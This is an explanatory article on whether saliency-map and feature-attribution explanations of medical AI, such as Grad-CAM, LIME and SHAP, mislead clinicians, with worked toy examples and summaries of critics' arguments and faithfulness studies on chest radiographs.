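# Do post-hoc explanations of medical AI give clinicians false reassurance?

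## What is a post-hoc explanation, and what is it meant to do for a clinician?

A post-hoc explanation is an account of a model's output that a separate method produces after the model has been trained. Such explanations have a use in medicine because many medical AI systems are black-box models, meaning that people can see their inputs and outputs but can't work out how one leads to the other by inspecting the model. For images, the explanation is usually a saliency map, or heatmap, an overlay that colours each part of the image by how much the method estimates it influenced the output.

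A clinician might open the chest radiograph of a patient with a cough and a fever and see that the software has displayed "pneumonia, 0.87" and a red patch over the lower right lung. *CheXNet* (Rajpurkar, Irvin and colleagues, 2017) presented such a system, a 121-layer neural network that takes a radiograph and outputs a probability of pneumonia and a heatmap. Commercial products have similar displays. Lunit INSIGHT CXR checks chest radiographs for ten findings, gives each a score from 0 to 100 and marks its location with a heatmap or a grayscale map, according to *Deep learning for pediatric chest x-ray diagnosis*. In the hospital that *Development of a new prognostic model to predict pneumonia outcome* describes, the program has processed every chest radiograph since March 2020. Doctors there scroll down from the original image to a copy that shows contours only where the score is above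 15%.

What does the red patch add to the number? The number by itself gives no location and no reason, and it may not even be the probability that it resembles. Pneumonia is rare in the collection of radiographs behind CheXNet. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, drew a test set from the same collection, and only 276 of its 21,834 images carried the pneumonia label. To make up for this, Rajpurkar and colleagues weighted each positive image more heavily in training, in proportion to its rarity. With about 78 negatives to each positive, a network that met this training objective perfectly would give 0.87 to images of which only some 8% carried the label. (Other products may scale their scores differently.)

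The patch at least narrows where the clinician has to look. If it lies over a hazy area that the clinician had also noticed, the software's output seems to agree with the clinician's reading. If it lies over the shoulder, or over a text marker in the corner of the film, something looks wrong. Whether either conclusion is justified is disputed, and depends partly on how these pictures are made.

### Black boxes and readable models

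Inspecting the inside of CheXNet would not help the clinician much. It is a convolutional network, the usual kind for images, which passes the picture through layers of small filters. Each filter produces a feature map, a grid of numbers that records how strongly one pattern appears at each place, and the next layer's filters respond to patterns in those grids. Training adjusts the weights of all the filters until the final score fits the labels. CheXNet's labels came from software that picked disease names out of radiology reports, so each image came with a yes or no but no description of what pneumonia looks like. Training therefore produces a very long list of weights, none of which has a medical name.

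Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring (2026), in *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations in Medical AI*, distinguish two kinds of opacity in such systems. Training opacity means that experts cannot tell how the training data led to the model's particular weights. Inference opacity means that they cannot tell, by inspection, why a given input leads to a given output, and this is the kind that concerns a clinician treating a patient. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, counts a model as a black box if it is too complicated for any human to comprehend or if it is proprietary. A commercial radiograph reader can easily be both, in which case publishing its code would not make it comprehensible.

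An inherently interpretable model is one whose workings people can read directly, without a second method to explain them. One example is CURB-65, a short scoring rule that doctors use to judge the severity of pneumonia. It gives the patient one point each for confusion, raised blood urea, fast breathing, low blood pressure and an age of 65 or over. A doctor who doubts a total of 3 can see which points produced it and dispute one of them. *Artificial intelligence in cardiovascular medicine* (Basile, Villaschi and colleagues, 2026) lists linear regression and decision trees as other examples. Machine learning can also produce such models. *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare* (Cinà, Röber and colleagues, 2025) cites a stroke prediction model that matched the most accurate algorithms and was as readable as a conventional clinical score.

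Rudin gives no general definition of interpretability because what people can understand depends on the field. She writes that designers usually constrain the form of the model, for instance by keeping the number of variables small or by requiring the predicted risk to rise whenever a certain measurement rises. Interpretable models therefore range from those in which a reader can see how all the variables act together to those with one or two such constraints.

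*The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016) distinguishes transparency ("how does the model work?") from post-hoc explanation ("what else can the model tell me?"). For CURB-65, the sum itself answers the transparency question. With a black-box model, the explainer performs a second calculation, and how closely its result matches what the model computed (its faithfulness) is a separate and contested question.

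Explanations also differ in scope. A local explanation concerns one prediction, such as the red patch on one patient's lung image, while a global explanation concerns the model's behaviour over many cases. Hatherley and colleagues give the example of a partial dependence plot, a curve showing how the output changes across a whole dataset as one input changes. Neither kind can replace the other because, as Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) note in *Why Should I Trust You?*, a feature can matter a great deal for one patient and little overall, or the reverse. Medical imaging research mostly offers local explanations. Of the 61 studies in the systematic review *Explainable artificial intelligence in dental imaging*, 49 offered only local ones.

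### How Grad-CAM makes a heatmap

The method behind most of these heatmaps is Grad-CAM, short for gradient-weighted class activation mapping, or one of its relatives. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) for 3D Medical Imaging*, a scoping review, found that family in 21 of 32 studies. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, designed it to work on almost any convolutional network without changing or retraining it. It goes as follows:

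1. Run the image through the network and keep the feature maps $A^1,\dots,A^K$ of the last convolutional layer, one for each channel. Selvaraju and colleagues chose this layer because it responds to complex patterns and still has a spatial layout, which the layers after it can lose.
2. Take the score $y^c$ for the class of interest $c$, here pneumonia, before the network turns it into a probability. For every cell of every channel, compute the gradient, that is, how fast the score would rise if the value in that cell rose slightly.
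3. Average the gradient over the $Z$ cells of each channel. The result, $\alpha_k^c$, is the weight of channel $k$.
4. Multiply each channel by its weight, add the channels up cell by cell, and set every negative total to zero. (ReLU is the name for that last operation.)
5. Stretch the small grid to the size of the image and colour it in.

Steps 2 to 4 in symbols:

$$\alpha_k^c=\frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i}\sum_{j}\frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A_{ij}^k},\qquad L^c=\mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k\Big)$$

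A toy network makes this concrete. Suppose that its last layer has only two channels, each a 2×2 grid:

$$A^1=\begin{pmatrix}4&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix},\qquad A^2=\begin{pmatrix}0&0\\2&2\end{pmatrix}$$

The network averages each channel over its four cells, which gives 1 for both. It then multiplies the averages by the output weights, 1 and 0.5, and adds a bias of 0. The pneumonia score is $1\times1+0.5\times1=1.5$.

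Now for the map. Raising any one cell of the first channel by a small amount raises that channel's average by a quarter of the amount, and the score by the same quarter, because the output weight is 1. So the gradient is 0.25 in every cell of the first channel and, by the same reasoning, 0.125 in every cell of the second. These are the weights $\alpha_1$ and $\alpha_2$. The output weights alone would give the weighted sum on the left, and Grad-CAM is that sum divided by 4:

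$$1\cdot A^1+0.5\cdot A^2=\begin{pmatrix}4&0\\1&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad L=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0.25&0.25\end{pmatrix}$$

The top left corner is bright, the bottom row is faint and the top right corner is dark. The sum before division is the older class activation map, or CAM, which Rajpurkar and colleagues used for CheXNet. CAM requires a network that averages its last feature maps and feeds the averages straight into the output, but Grad-CAM does not. Where both methods work, the division makes no visible difference because it dims all the cells equally.

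The four values of the Grad-CAM map add up to 1.5, which is the score. This follows from a general result that Chapagai and colleagues set out. In any network that ends with averaging and a linear layer, the full map summed over the image is proportional to the score minus its bias. The heatmap spreads the score back over the image, so it adds location but no evidence beyond what already went into the score.

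The full map also includes negative cells, which Grad-CAM discards. If the second output weight changes from 0.5 to −0.5, the bottom row counts against pneumonia and the score drops to 0.5, but the map shows the same bright corner as before and nothing below it. A clinician looking at a standard heatmap therefore sees only the regions that support pneumonia. Selvaraju and colleagues discarded negative cells because they wanted to show the regions that support the class, and they expected negative cells to belong to other categories in the image. They also describe a variant that reverses the sign of the gradient to highlight the regions that count against the class.

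The map also depends on which finding it explains. If the same toy network had a second output for fluid around the lung, with weights 0 and 2, the map for that output would be dark on top and evenly lit along the bottom, even though the image and the channels would be the same.

Real maps are larger than 2×2 but coarser than their smooth look suggests. The convolutional network that Chapagai and colleagues trained takes in radiographs of 320×320 pixels and ends in a grid of 10×10 cells with 1,024 channels. Each cell therefore covers a block of 32×32 pixels, and the soft edges of the glow come from enlarging the map.

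### LIME and SHAP

Grad-CAM needs access to the inside of the network, but Ribeiro and colleagues designed LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) to use only inputs and outputs, so it works with any model. For a radiograph, LIME divides the image into patches of similar pixels, blanks out random sets of patches and runs each altered copy through the model. Chapagai and colleagues used 1,000 copies for each explanation. LIME then fits a simple linear model that predicts the original model's output from which patches were present, giving the most weight to the copies closest to the unaltered image. It highlights the patches with the largest positive weights in the linear model. For a table of symptoms, LIME produces a short list of those that count for or against the prediction. In an example from Ribeiro and colleagues, sneezing and headache count toward a prediction of flu,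 and the absence of fatigue counts against it. Each explanation requires many runs of the model, and *Deep learning interpretability in neuroimaging*, a survey, rates gradient methods as much faster. The choice of patches also limits what LIME can explain. Ribeiro and colleagues mention a model that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro", which no list of present and absent patches could explain. LIME presumably couldn't show that a model relied on a radiograph's overall exposure either.

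SHAP (Shapley additive explanations), from Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, divides the difference between a model's output and a baseline among the features. The baseline is the output expected before knowing anything about the patient. Suppose a model's average output is 0.10 and it gives 0.80 for a patient with fever and low oxygen, which leaves 0.70 to divide. If learning of the fever first raises the expected output to 0.30, fever adds 0.20 and oxygen adds the other 0.50. If learning of the low oxygen first raises it to 0.40, oxygen adds 0.30 and fever adds 0.40. SHAP averages over all the orders, so fever gets 0.30 and oxygen 0.40. The rule comes from Shapley values in game theory, which divide a joint gain among players. Lundberg and Lee prove that no other way of adding up contributions satisfies three conditions: the baseline and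 the shares add up exactly to the output, a feature missing from the input gets no share, and a feature's share never falls when a change to the model makes its contribution larger. The number of combinations grows rapidly as features are added, so practical versions rely on sampling and often treat the features as independent, which vital signs and blood tests seldom are. SHAP values are also relative to the baseline, so in a linear model with independent features, a feature on which the patient is exactly average gets zero, however large its weight.

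In medicine, different methods tend to be used for different types of data. *Capsule Neural Networks with Bayesian Optimization for Pediatric Pneumonia Detection* describes SHAP and LIME as mostly confined to tabular data, and Grad-CAM as the de facto standard for images. The division is not strict, since imaging studies also use methods like SHAP and LIME. Among 305 studies with post-hoc methods in *Explainable AI in Cancer Imaging*, a scoping review, 163 used visualizations such as Grad-CAM and 111 used feature-relevance methods such as SHAP and LIME.

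### A heatmap is not an outline of the lesion

All three methods produce attributions, which assign shares of a model's output to parts of its input. On the screen, an attribution is easy to confuse with a segmentation, which is a model's outline of an organ or a lesion. A segmentation model trains on outlines, typically drawn by people, and training penalizes it for every misplaced edge. Its outline is a prediction about the patient that a radiologist can judge right or wrong.

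CheXNet was trained as a yes-or-no classifier for pneumonia, without outlines of the disease. Its heatmap attributes the classifier's score to regions of the image. If the score depends on something beside the lesion, an accurate heatmap will highlight that area and be useless as an outline of the lesion. Chapagai and colleagues computed Grad-CAM maps from their disease classifier and used a separate segmentation model to find the lungs and heart, so that they could measure how much of the attribution fell inside the chest.

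The border of the red patch also depends on which cutoff someone chooses. To test how well Grad-CAM locates objects, Selvaraju and colleagues kept everything above 15% of the map's maximum and drew a box around the largest connected piece. In the toy map, that cutoff keeps three cells. A cutoff of 30% would keep one, so the apparent lesion would shrink to a third of its size with no change in the model or the patient.

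### The promises

The case for explanations starts from what clinicians lack without them. Hatherley and colleagues, drawing on Maya Krishnan's work, describe three problems that are said to follow when a clinician cannot understand how a system reached its output. The clinician has no justification for accepting the output, cannot detect bias or spurious reasoning behind it, and has no rational way to settle a disagreement with it. Ribeiro and colleagues add that there are two things to trust or distrust here, the single prediction and the model as a whole. Explanations are supposed to help with both, and their proponents have made five promises for them:

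- Clinicians will place warranted trust in the software, relying on it where it deserves reliance and holding back where it does not.
- A clinician who sees what a prediction rests on can compare that with medical knowledge and catch the error when the two do not fit, as a doctor might with the list of flu symptoms.
- Explanations will expose bias, as when the heatmaps of Selvaraju and colleagues revealed that a network was telling doctors from nurses by face and hairstyle.
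- Hospitals, developers and courts will be able to hold someone accountable for a decision because there is a record of what went into it, a hope that lawmakers in some countries have begun to turn into transparency duties.
- The doctor will be able to justify the decision to the patient, with reasons to offer beyond the fact that the computer gave a high number.

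## What do the critics argue?

Critics dispute most of these promises, and most of their arguments appear in three papers. Rudin (2019) covers high-stakes decisions in general, from bail hearings to medicine. *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care* (Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam, 2021) and *Beware explanations from AI in health care* (Babic, Gerke and colleagues, 2021) cover only health care. The three papers share much of their reasoning but recommend different remedies. Ghassemi's group wants rigorous validation, Babic's group wants regulators not to require explanations, and Rudin wants models that need no separate explanation.

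### One patient or many

Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam object mainly to using an explanation to justify a single output. Holm (2023), in *On the Justified Use of AI Decision Support in Evidence-Based Medicine*, reports that they do value post-hoc explanations as an aid to developing fair and reliable systems. According to Cinà and colleagues, the three critics oppose using them for individual patients because users often cannot tell whether an explanation makes sense for a particular case and fall back on unwarranted intuition.

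The number of cases matters because a developer with a thousand heatmaps and their confirmed diagnoses can count how often the colour falls outside the lungs and check whether that happens more often when the model is wrong. The developer can also test a suspicion by covering part of each image and running the model again. A clinician has only one heatmap and doesn't yet know the diagnosis.

The main obstacle in the individual case is what Holm calls the interpretability gap. A heatmap of the lungs does not show what about a highlighted area mattered to the model's output. The clinician has to fill that in and, since people tend to confirm what they already perceive, will probably assume that the model responded to the same features a clinician would.

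*Evidence, ethics and the promise of artificial intelligence in psychiatry* (McCradden, Hui and Buchman, 2022) attributes a further claim to the same paper, that there is no computationally reliable way to tell whether an explanation is specific to this patient or reflects how the model operates in general. A Grad-CAM map can mix the two. In the toy network of the previous section, the channel weights depend only on the output layer, so they are the same for every patient, while the feature maps come from the patient's own image. A patch over the lower right lung might appear because of something in this film, or because the network responds to that region in almost everyone. It is impossible to tell which from one map, though comparing many maps might help.

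Ghassemi and her co-authors recommend validating models thoroughly across many different populations, much as medicine accepts some drugs on trial evidence without knowing how they work. Ghassemi made a similar argument in a September 2020 talk, described in the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Trust and accuracy*. She said that doctors need to know when a model is likely to be wrong, for instance because its training data came from a different population, and that explanations should be used to audit and monitor the system.

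### Ersatz understanding

Babic and colleagues begin with how an explainer comes about. Its designers fit a second, simpler function to the outputs of the black box, and not to the patients' diagnoses. Babic and Cohen (2023), in *The Algorithmic Explainability “Bait and Switch”*, put this in symbols. Let $g$ be the true relation between a patient's features and the disease, $f$ the black box and $h$ the explainer. Training brings $f$ close to $g$, and the explainer then brings $h$ close to $f$:

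$$h\approx f\approx g$$

A doctor who treats the explanation $h$ as information about the disease is relying on two approximations, because $h$ approximates the model $f$, and $f$ approximates the true relationship $g$ between patient data and the disease. A good fit between $h$ and $f$ is no evidence that $f$ fits $g$.

Babic and colleagues say a post-hoc explanation gives the doctor "ersatz understanding". The doctor has a rationale for the output and feels better informed about the model, but the rationale may have no causal connection to the output. An inherently interpretable model uses a single function to produce both the output and the explanation, so people can check the quality of its explanations before anyone uses it. They have no guarantee that a post-hoc explanation of the next patient's image will be good.

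The critics' second complaint is that the explanations are not robust. Similar inputs should get similar explanations, but changing a few pixels can produce a very different, even conflicting, explanation, and experts may be unable to say why. If the highlighted area moved from one lung to the other between two nearly identical X-rays, a doctor would be right to question the explanation method.

Babic and colleagues also doubt that post-hoc explanations make medical AI more accountable. After a mistake, an investigator wants to retrace the steps that led to it. A post-hoc explanation only approximates the function that produced the output, so it can mislead the investigator about the cause. Many systems also chain several components, each of which may be a black box, and the investigator would then have to combine several partial explanations.

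The critics also argue that explanations can do harm when they fail. People turn fragments of information into stories, and medicine has a long history of practices that seemed to make sense but turned out not to work. A deceptively simple rationale can make a clinician overconfident, especially one who already defers too much to machines. A legal requirement for explanations could also rule out models that are hard to approximate, which may be the most accurate ones in image recognition.

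These arguments are against a rule that would make explanations a condition for selling a medical device. Babic and colleagues want regulators to put more weight on clinical trials for higher-risk devices. They accept that researchers can use explanations to generate hypotheses to test. When a model decides who gets one of a limited number of dialysis machines, they want it to be inherently interpretable from the outset, even if that makes it somewhat less accurate, because fairness requires that people can know the rules in advance.

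In their later article, Babic and Cohen add that explanations are neither unique nor sincere. LIME shows why they are not unique. Someone has to choose how to measure the misfit between the simple model and the black box, how much weight to give nearby copies of the image, and how complex the simple model may be. None of these choices follows from the mathematics, and different choices can yield different explanations of the same output.

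Hatherley and colleagues use "insincere" to mean that the stated reason need not be the actual one. They give the example of a manager who turns down a proposal for lack of money but in fact fears for her own role. Lack of money may be a good reason, but anyone who then finds the money will learn that it doesn't change her decision. A clinician would be in the same position if a heatmap seemed to attribute a pneumonia score to a hazy area that had little to do with it, because the haze could clear without changing the score.

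### Can an explanation be faithful without replacing the model?

Rudin's best-known argument is that a post-hoc explanation must be wrong somewhere. If it matched the model's computation exactly, it would be equal to the model, and nobody would need the black box. An explainer that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong in one case in ten. Rudin concludes that its users can trust neither the explanation nor the model.

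That conclusion seems hasty. Doctors rely on many tests that are wrong more than one time in ten, and they can do so because they know roughly how often the tests fail and in which patients. Such error rates are hard to establish for explainers because, as Cinà and colleagues acknowledge, explanations have no obvious ground truth to check them against.

The argument also fits some methods better than others. LIME builds a substitute model, whose predictions can disagree with the original's. Grad-CAM computes a quantity exactly from the network and makes no predictions. The resulting map leaves a lot out, which Rudin treats as a separate fault. But leaving things out is not always a fault. Holm points out that the ideal gas law is also a simplification, and it still helps people understand real gases. He accepts that explainers would have to meet the standards of validated scientific idealizations,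 and regards that as the real challenge.

Rudin's stronger argument is that an explainer can predict a black box's outputs well and still be wrong about which features the black box uses. Her example is COMPAS, a proprietary score that American courts use to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again. Journalists at ProPublica approximated its scores with a simple model that depended on race, and concluded that COMPAS did too. But age and criminal history correlate with race in the data, so a model that uses only those two could produce much the same scores.

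Rudin shows two saliency maps of the same photograph, one for the label "Siberian husky" and one for "transverse flute", that look almost the same. This doesn't happen with every method (the toy network gave different maps for pneumonia and for fluid), but Rudin argues that it is common because saliency maps tend to highlight edges. Researchers usually publish only the map for the correct label, so readers can't see that the maps for other labels look similar.

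Rudin proposes that for certain high-stakes decisions, nobody should deploy a black box if an interpretable model performs equally well, or at least that companies should have to report how accurate an interpretable model would be. The effect of these proposals depends on whether interpretable models can perform as well as black boxes. Rudin writes that she has never seen a high-stakes application that needed a complete black box, and that some interpretability can be built into image models without loss of accuracy. Babic and colleagues think that insisting on interpretable models would mean giving up deep learning and whatever benefits it brings.

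Readable models may not prevent overconfidence either. In her 2020 talk, Ghassemi cited an experiment in which people were less likely to catch the same obvious errors when the model displayed its weighting formula than when it was a black box.

### The shared argument in five steps

None of the three papers sets out the argument in quite this form, but their common reasoning about heatmaps runs as follows:

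1. A post-hoc explanation approximates the model, or summarizes part of what it computes.
2. Even a faithful heatmap shows where the influence on the score came from, but not what in that place had the influence, or why.
3. The reader supplies the missing reason, and tends to supply a medically sensible one.
4. Plausible maps therefore accompany wrong outputs as well as right ones.
5. So the map raises the reader's confidence without improving the reader's ability to tell right outputs from wrong ones.

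Rudin argues for the first two steps at length, and Babic and colleagues argue for the first. The third is central to Ghassemi and colleagues' paper. Later writers have adopted the conclusion. *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?* warns that explanations may seem much more reassuring than they are, and *Scientific Explanations in Health Sciences* (2026) warns that saliency maps can raise confidence even when they are unfaithful.

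Consider again the patient with a cough, a score of 0.87 and a red patch over the lower right lung. Suppose that the patch covers a faint opacity, a blood vessel and a short stretch of wire from a heart monitor. Three different networks could produce it. Network A responds to the opacity, which is what a radiologist would hope. Network B mistakes the vessel for disease. Network C responds to the wire, because patients on monitors are sicker and more of them had pneumonia in the training data. Because Grad-CAM adds up the channels, the brightest cell might come about like this (the numbers are invented, and the channels are far tidier than real ones):

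| Pattern the channel responds to | Network A | Network B | Network C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazy opacity | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Blood vessel | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.05 |
| Monitor wire | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.90 |
| **Brightness on the map** | **1.00** | **1.00** | **1.00** |

The three maps are identical, and each is an accurate sum, but adding the contributions together removes what the clinician needs to know. Showing them separately would be of limited help, because the channels of a real network are not labelled as they are in the table.

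The clinician had already noticed the opacity but was unsure about it. When she sees the red patch on top of it, she assumes the software has found the same thing and feels surer. She has gained something like a second opinion if the hospital uses Network A, but if it uses Network C, she has learned only that the patient is wearing a monitor. Another patient with an old scar in the same place and the same wire across it could get the same score and the same patch without having pneumonia.

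Chanda, Hauser and colleagues (2024), in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, describe the same difficulty for skin lesions. If the highlighted part of a lesion contains both a real sign of melanoma and a ruler or a surgeon's pen mark, the dermatologist can't be sure which of them produced the diagnosis. Chanda and colleagues want explanations that close this gap, and they built a system designed to give dermatologists more precise, domain-specific ones. Holm similarly suggests adding a text that names the features in a highlighted area. This would narrow the gap in step 2, but step 1 would apply to the text too, because it is also machine output. If Network C came with a caption generator that had learned to write "opacity" under patches in the lower lung, the clinician would be worse off than with no caption.

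*Designing Interpretable ML System to Enhance Trust in Healthcare* (2023) holds that LIME and SHAP have the same interpretability gap as heatmaps. Cinà and colleagues reply that this depends on the data. A pixel has no meaning by itself, so nobody can tell whether the model recognized the kidney that the doctor sees in the highlighted area. Body mass index and blood glucose have clear meanings, so a doctor who learns that they drove a prediction can at least ask whether that is sensible. McCradden and colleagues give a harder example from psychiatry. If the explanation for a high predicted suicide risk is "history of suicidality", the psychiatrist understands the phrase but has no objective way to verify that this history matters to the patient's present state. Even when an explanation of tabular data names a feature the reader understands, the reader still has to work out why it matters.

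### Which steps need evidence

Steps 1 and 2 are mainly conceptual: they follow from what the methods compute, so no survey of doctors could refute them. How far a given method departs from the model still has to be measured, because an approximation can be close enough for its purpose. Step 3 is a claim about psychology. A careful reader could look at the patch and refuse to guess what caused it, so only studies of clinicians can show how many of them guess and what they guess.

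Step 4 is conceptual if it means only that a wrong output can come with a plausible map, as the wire example shows. But step 5 requires more. Imagine that the software flags 100 radiographs as pneumonia and is right about 60 of them. Suppose first that the map looks plausible for 54 of the 60 right outputs and 36 of the 40 wrong ones. Then 54 of the 90 outputs with plausible maps are right, which is 60%, the same as for all 100. A clinician who felt surer on seeing a plausible map would be falsely reassured.

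Suppose instead that only 18 of the 40 wrong outputs have plausible maps. Then 54 of the 72 outputs with plausible maps are right, or 75%. Step 4 still holds, because some wrong outputs have plausible maps, but a clinician who trusts those 72 outputs more is now right to do so. The argument therefore depends on how often the maps of wrong outputs look plausible compared with those of right ones, and on whether clinicians adjust their confidence by about the right amount. Both are empirical questions, and the answers may differ between models, diseases and methods.

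### The weak and the strong conclusion

People in this debate confuse the claim that a heatmap cannot justify a decision about an individual patient with the stronger claim that post-hoc explanations have no use in health care, either at the bedside or in developing models.

Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam hold the weak conclusion, as does Santa Clara University's *Beyond Explainability*, which objects to explanations of individual predictions. This conclusion needs only the first two steps, and arguably only the second. If the map is the same whether the score came from an opacity or a wire, it cannot show that the score had a good basis. Hatherley and colleagues add that explanations in general have this limitation, because a person can know how a model reached its output without knowing whether the output is true. Even CURB-65 has this limitation, since a doctor needs data on past patients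 to know what a total of 3 means for the current patient.

The weak conclusion may not be permanent. Harvard Catalyst's *Approach to Demystify Black Box AI Not Ready for Prime Time* quotes researchers who found saliency maps "not yet reliable enough" to validate individual clinical decisions. The word "yet" suggests that better engineering could fix the problem. It may fix instability and poor faithfulness, but even a perfectly stable and faithful heatmap would still leave the clinician with the three networks. To get past step 2, developers would need a different kind of explanation. *Scientific Explanations in Health Sciences* discusses one candidate, a system that makes the smallest change to a chest radiograph that would have altered the diagnosis. If the altered image lacked the wire but still had the opacity, the clinician would learn that the diagnosis had depended on the wire, which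 no heatmap could show.

None of the three papers defends the strong conclusion. Ghassemi and her co-authors accept explanations in development, and Babic and colleagues accept them in research. Rudin comes closest, because she wants people to stop explaining black boxes for high-stakes decisions. But she also discusses a network that had picked up on the word "portable" in chest radiographs, which indicated the type of X-ray machine, and writes that even an explainable model would have revealed the problem.

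Hatherley and colleagues attribute to the critics a claim that falls between the two conclusions, which is that explanations do not help the clinicians who use them and may make them less safe. They direct most of their defence against this claim. They grant that explanations may be unable to justify a model's outputs, but deny step 5, arguing that explanations can still make clinicians more accurate and give them evidence for their own decisions.

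## Does a heatmap show what the model used?

The first step of the critics' argument doesn't establish how far a given heatmap departs from the model it explains. Researchers have no reference heatmap to compare it with, so they test its faithfulness indirectly. They damage the model and see whether the map changes, blank out the highlighted area and see whether the score changes, or train the same network twice and compare the maps. Asking doctors whether a map looks sensible tests its plausibility rather than its faithfulness.

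### Scrambling the weights

A network's weights hold everything it has learned from its training data. If replacing them with random numbers leaves the map unchanged, the map can't have depended on what the network had learned. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) turned this into a test in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. They took Inception v3, a convolutional network trained on photographs of objects and animals, and randomized its weights block by block from the output back to the input, in 17 stages. After each stage they recomputed the maps.

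The toy network from the first section shows what a pass looks like. Its output weights were 1 and 0.5, and Grad-CAM lit the top left corner brightly and the bottom row faintly. Suppose that scrambling changes the output weights to −0.3 and 0.8:

$$L=\mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\tfrac14\big[-0.3\,A^1+0.8\,A^2\big]\Big)=\begin{pmatrix}0&0\\0.4&0.4\end{pmatrix}$$

The corner goes dark and the bottom row becomes the brightest, so the map did depend on the weights. An edge detector, a program that traces sharp changes in brightness, would fail the same test because it draws the same outline of the ribs whichever network is installed.

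Grad-CAM passed, and so did the plain gradient, which colours each pixel by how fast the score would change if that pixel changed. Guided Backpropagation failed because its maps hardly changed even when the whole network was random. It also computes a gradient, but it discards the negative values at each layer on the way back to the image. Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies Guided Backpropagation's maps by Grad-CAM's to get finer detail, failed as well. Adebayo and colleagues found that the failing maps closely resembled the output of an edge detector. They looked convincing because they traced the outline of the bird.

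Integrated Gradients was harder to judge. This method adds up gradients along a path from a blank image to the real one, then multiplies the total by the difference between the two images. The multiplication keeps the image visible in the heatmap, so the bird was still recognizable after several blocks of the network were randomized. But the signs of the values became arbitrary almost as soon as the top layers were randomized, which a viewer who looked only at the strength of the colours would have missed.

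In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues instead shuffled the labels of small pictures of digits and clothing, then trained networks until they had memorized over 95% of the shuffled labels. On new pictures, these networks did no better than chance. Grad-CAM's maps changed and became more disconnected, but Guided Backpropagation still marked most of the digit as evidence for the label. The medical version of this test is to assign diagnoses to CT scans at random and retrain the model. If the maps don't change, they didn't explain anything about how scans relate to diagnoses.

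Passing a test proves much less than failing one. A program that drew random blotches, using the network's weights as its seed, would pass the first test. The result also depends on the measure used to compare two maps. A common one is structural similarity (SSIM), which is 0 when two images share no structure and 1 when they are identical. By this measure, Grad-CAM's maps for the photographs stayed about as close to the originals as the maps from the two methods that failed.

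The failures are open to question too. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) reports that the results depend on the images. Its experiments used pictures that combined two objects, such as a digit and a shape, with one network trained to name the digit and another to name the shape. Guided Backpropagation passed with these pictures. Its maps highlighted the object that determined the label and looked different from those of a network with random weights. The results probably differ because an ordinary photograph often contains only one prominent object, so a map of the edges covers much the same area as a map of the evidence.

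### Four tests on chest radiographs

Arun, Gaw and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging*, applied the scrambling test to medical images and added three others. They used 10,675 radiographs from a collection on pneumothorax (air between the lung and the chest wall) and 14,863 from one on pneumonia. They trained classifiers on each collection and computed maps with eight methods. They tested whether each map located the disease, whether it changed when they randomized the weights, whether it stayed similar when they retrained the same network, and whether it stayed similar when they trained a network with a different architecture.

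To score location, the study treated each pixel's brightness as a prediction that the pixel belonged to the lesion, and measured the area under the precision-recall curve. A map that covers the whole lesion and nothing else scores 1. The study also scored an uninformative baseline, the average of all the outlines or boxes in the training and validation images, which is the same for every patient. On the pneumonia images, this average scored 0.465, higher than seven of the eight methods. Only XRAI, a relative of Integrated Gradients that adds whole regions of the image at a time, scored higher, at 0.519. A network trained to draw boxes around pneumonia scored 0.596. On pneumothorax, the average scored 0.142, XRAI 0.224 and a segmentation network 0.404, while Grad-CAM did not differ significantly from the average.

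The table gives results for four of the methods, with pneumothorax first and pneumonia second. In the last two columns, "yes" means an average SSIM above 0.5.

| Method | Beats the average outline or box | Changes when weights are random | Similar after retraining | Similar in another architecture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | no / no | yes / yes | no / yes | no / yes |
| Guided Backpropagation | no / no | yes / yes | no / yes | no / no |
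| Integrated Gradients | no / no | no / no | no / no | no / no |
| XRAI | yes / yes | no / no | yes / yes | no / yes |

XRAI located disease best and was the most repeatable, but it failed the scrambling test on both collections because its maps changed too little when the model's trained weights were replaced with random ones. This is roughly what one would expect from a method whose shapes come largely from the film. Training did have some effect on the maps, which located disease better with trained weights than with random ones. Still, a doctor who chose a method by how well its maps matched the lesions would choose XRAI despite its failure on the scrambling test.

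Guided Backpropagation passed here after failing in the earlier study, although Julius Adebayo worked on both studies and both scrambled an Inception v3 network. Arun and colleagues used different images and a different standard: a method passed if scrambling changed its map at least as much as switching to another patient's radiograph did. They also mention a study in which ophthalmologists and optometrists rated Guided Backpropagation highly as an explanation. A clinician's approval of a map is weak evidence that the map is faithful to the model.

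The repeatability results are harder to interpret. If one training run produced a network that relied on an opacity in the right lung and another produced one that relied on a wire over the left, faithful heatmaps would have to differ. Arun and colleagues accept that two models need not have the same explanation, but they consider some stability desirable. Stability matters in practice because a hospital that installs a retrained version of its software may find that the heatmap highlights a different part of the same X-ray, even though the score is the same.

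Scoring a heatmap by its overlap with the lesion has a similar problem. A chest tube is a sign that a patient has had a pneumothorax, so a classifier may rely on the tube. A faithful map of that classifier would score badly because much of the tube lies outside the lesion. A poor score can therefore mean either that the map misrepresents the model or that the model relies on the wrong thing.

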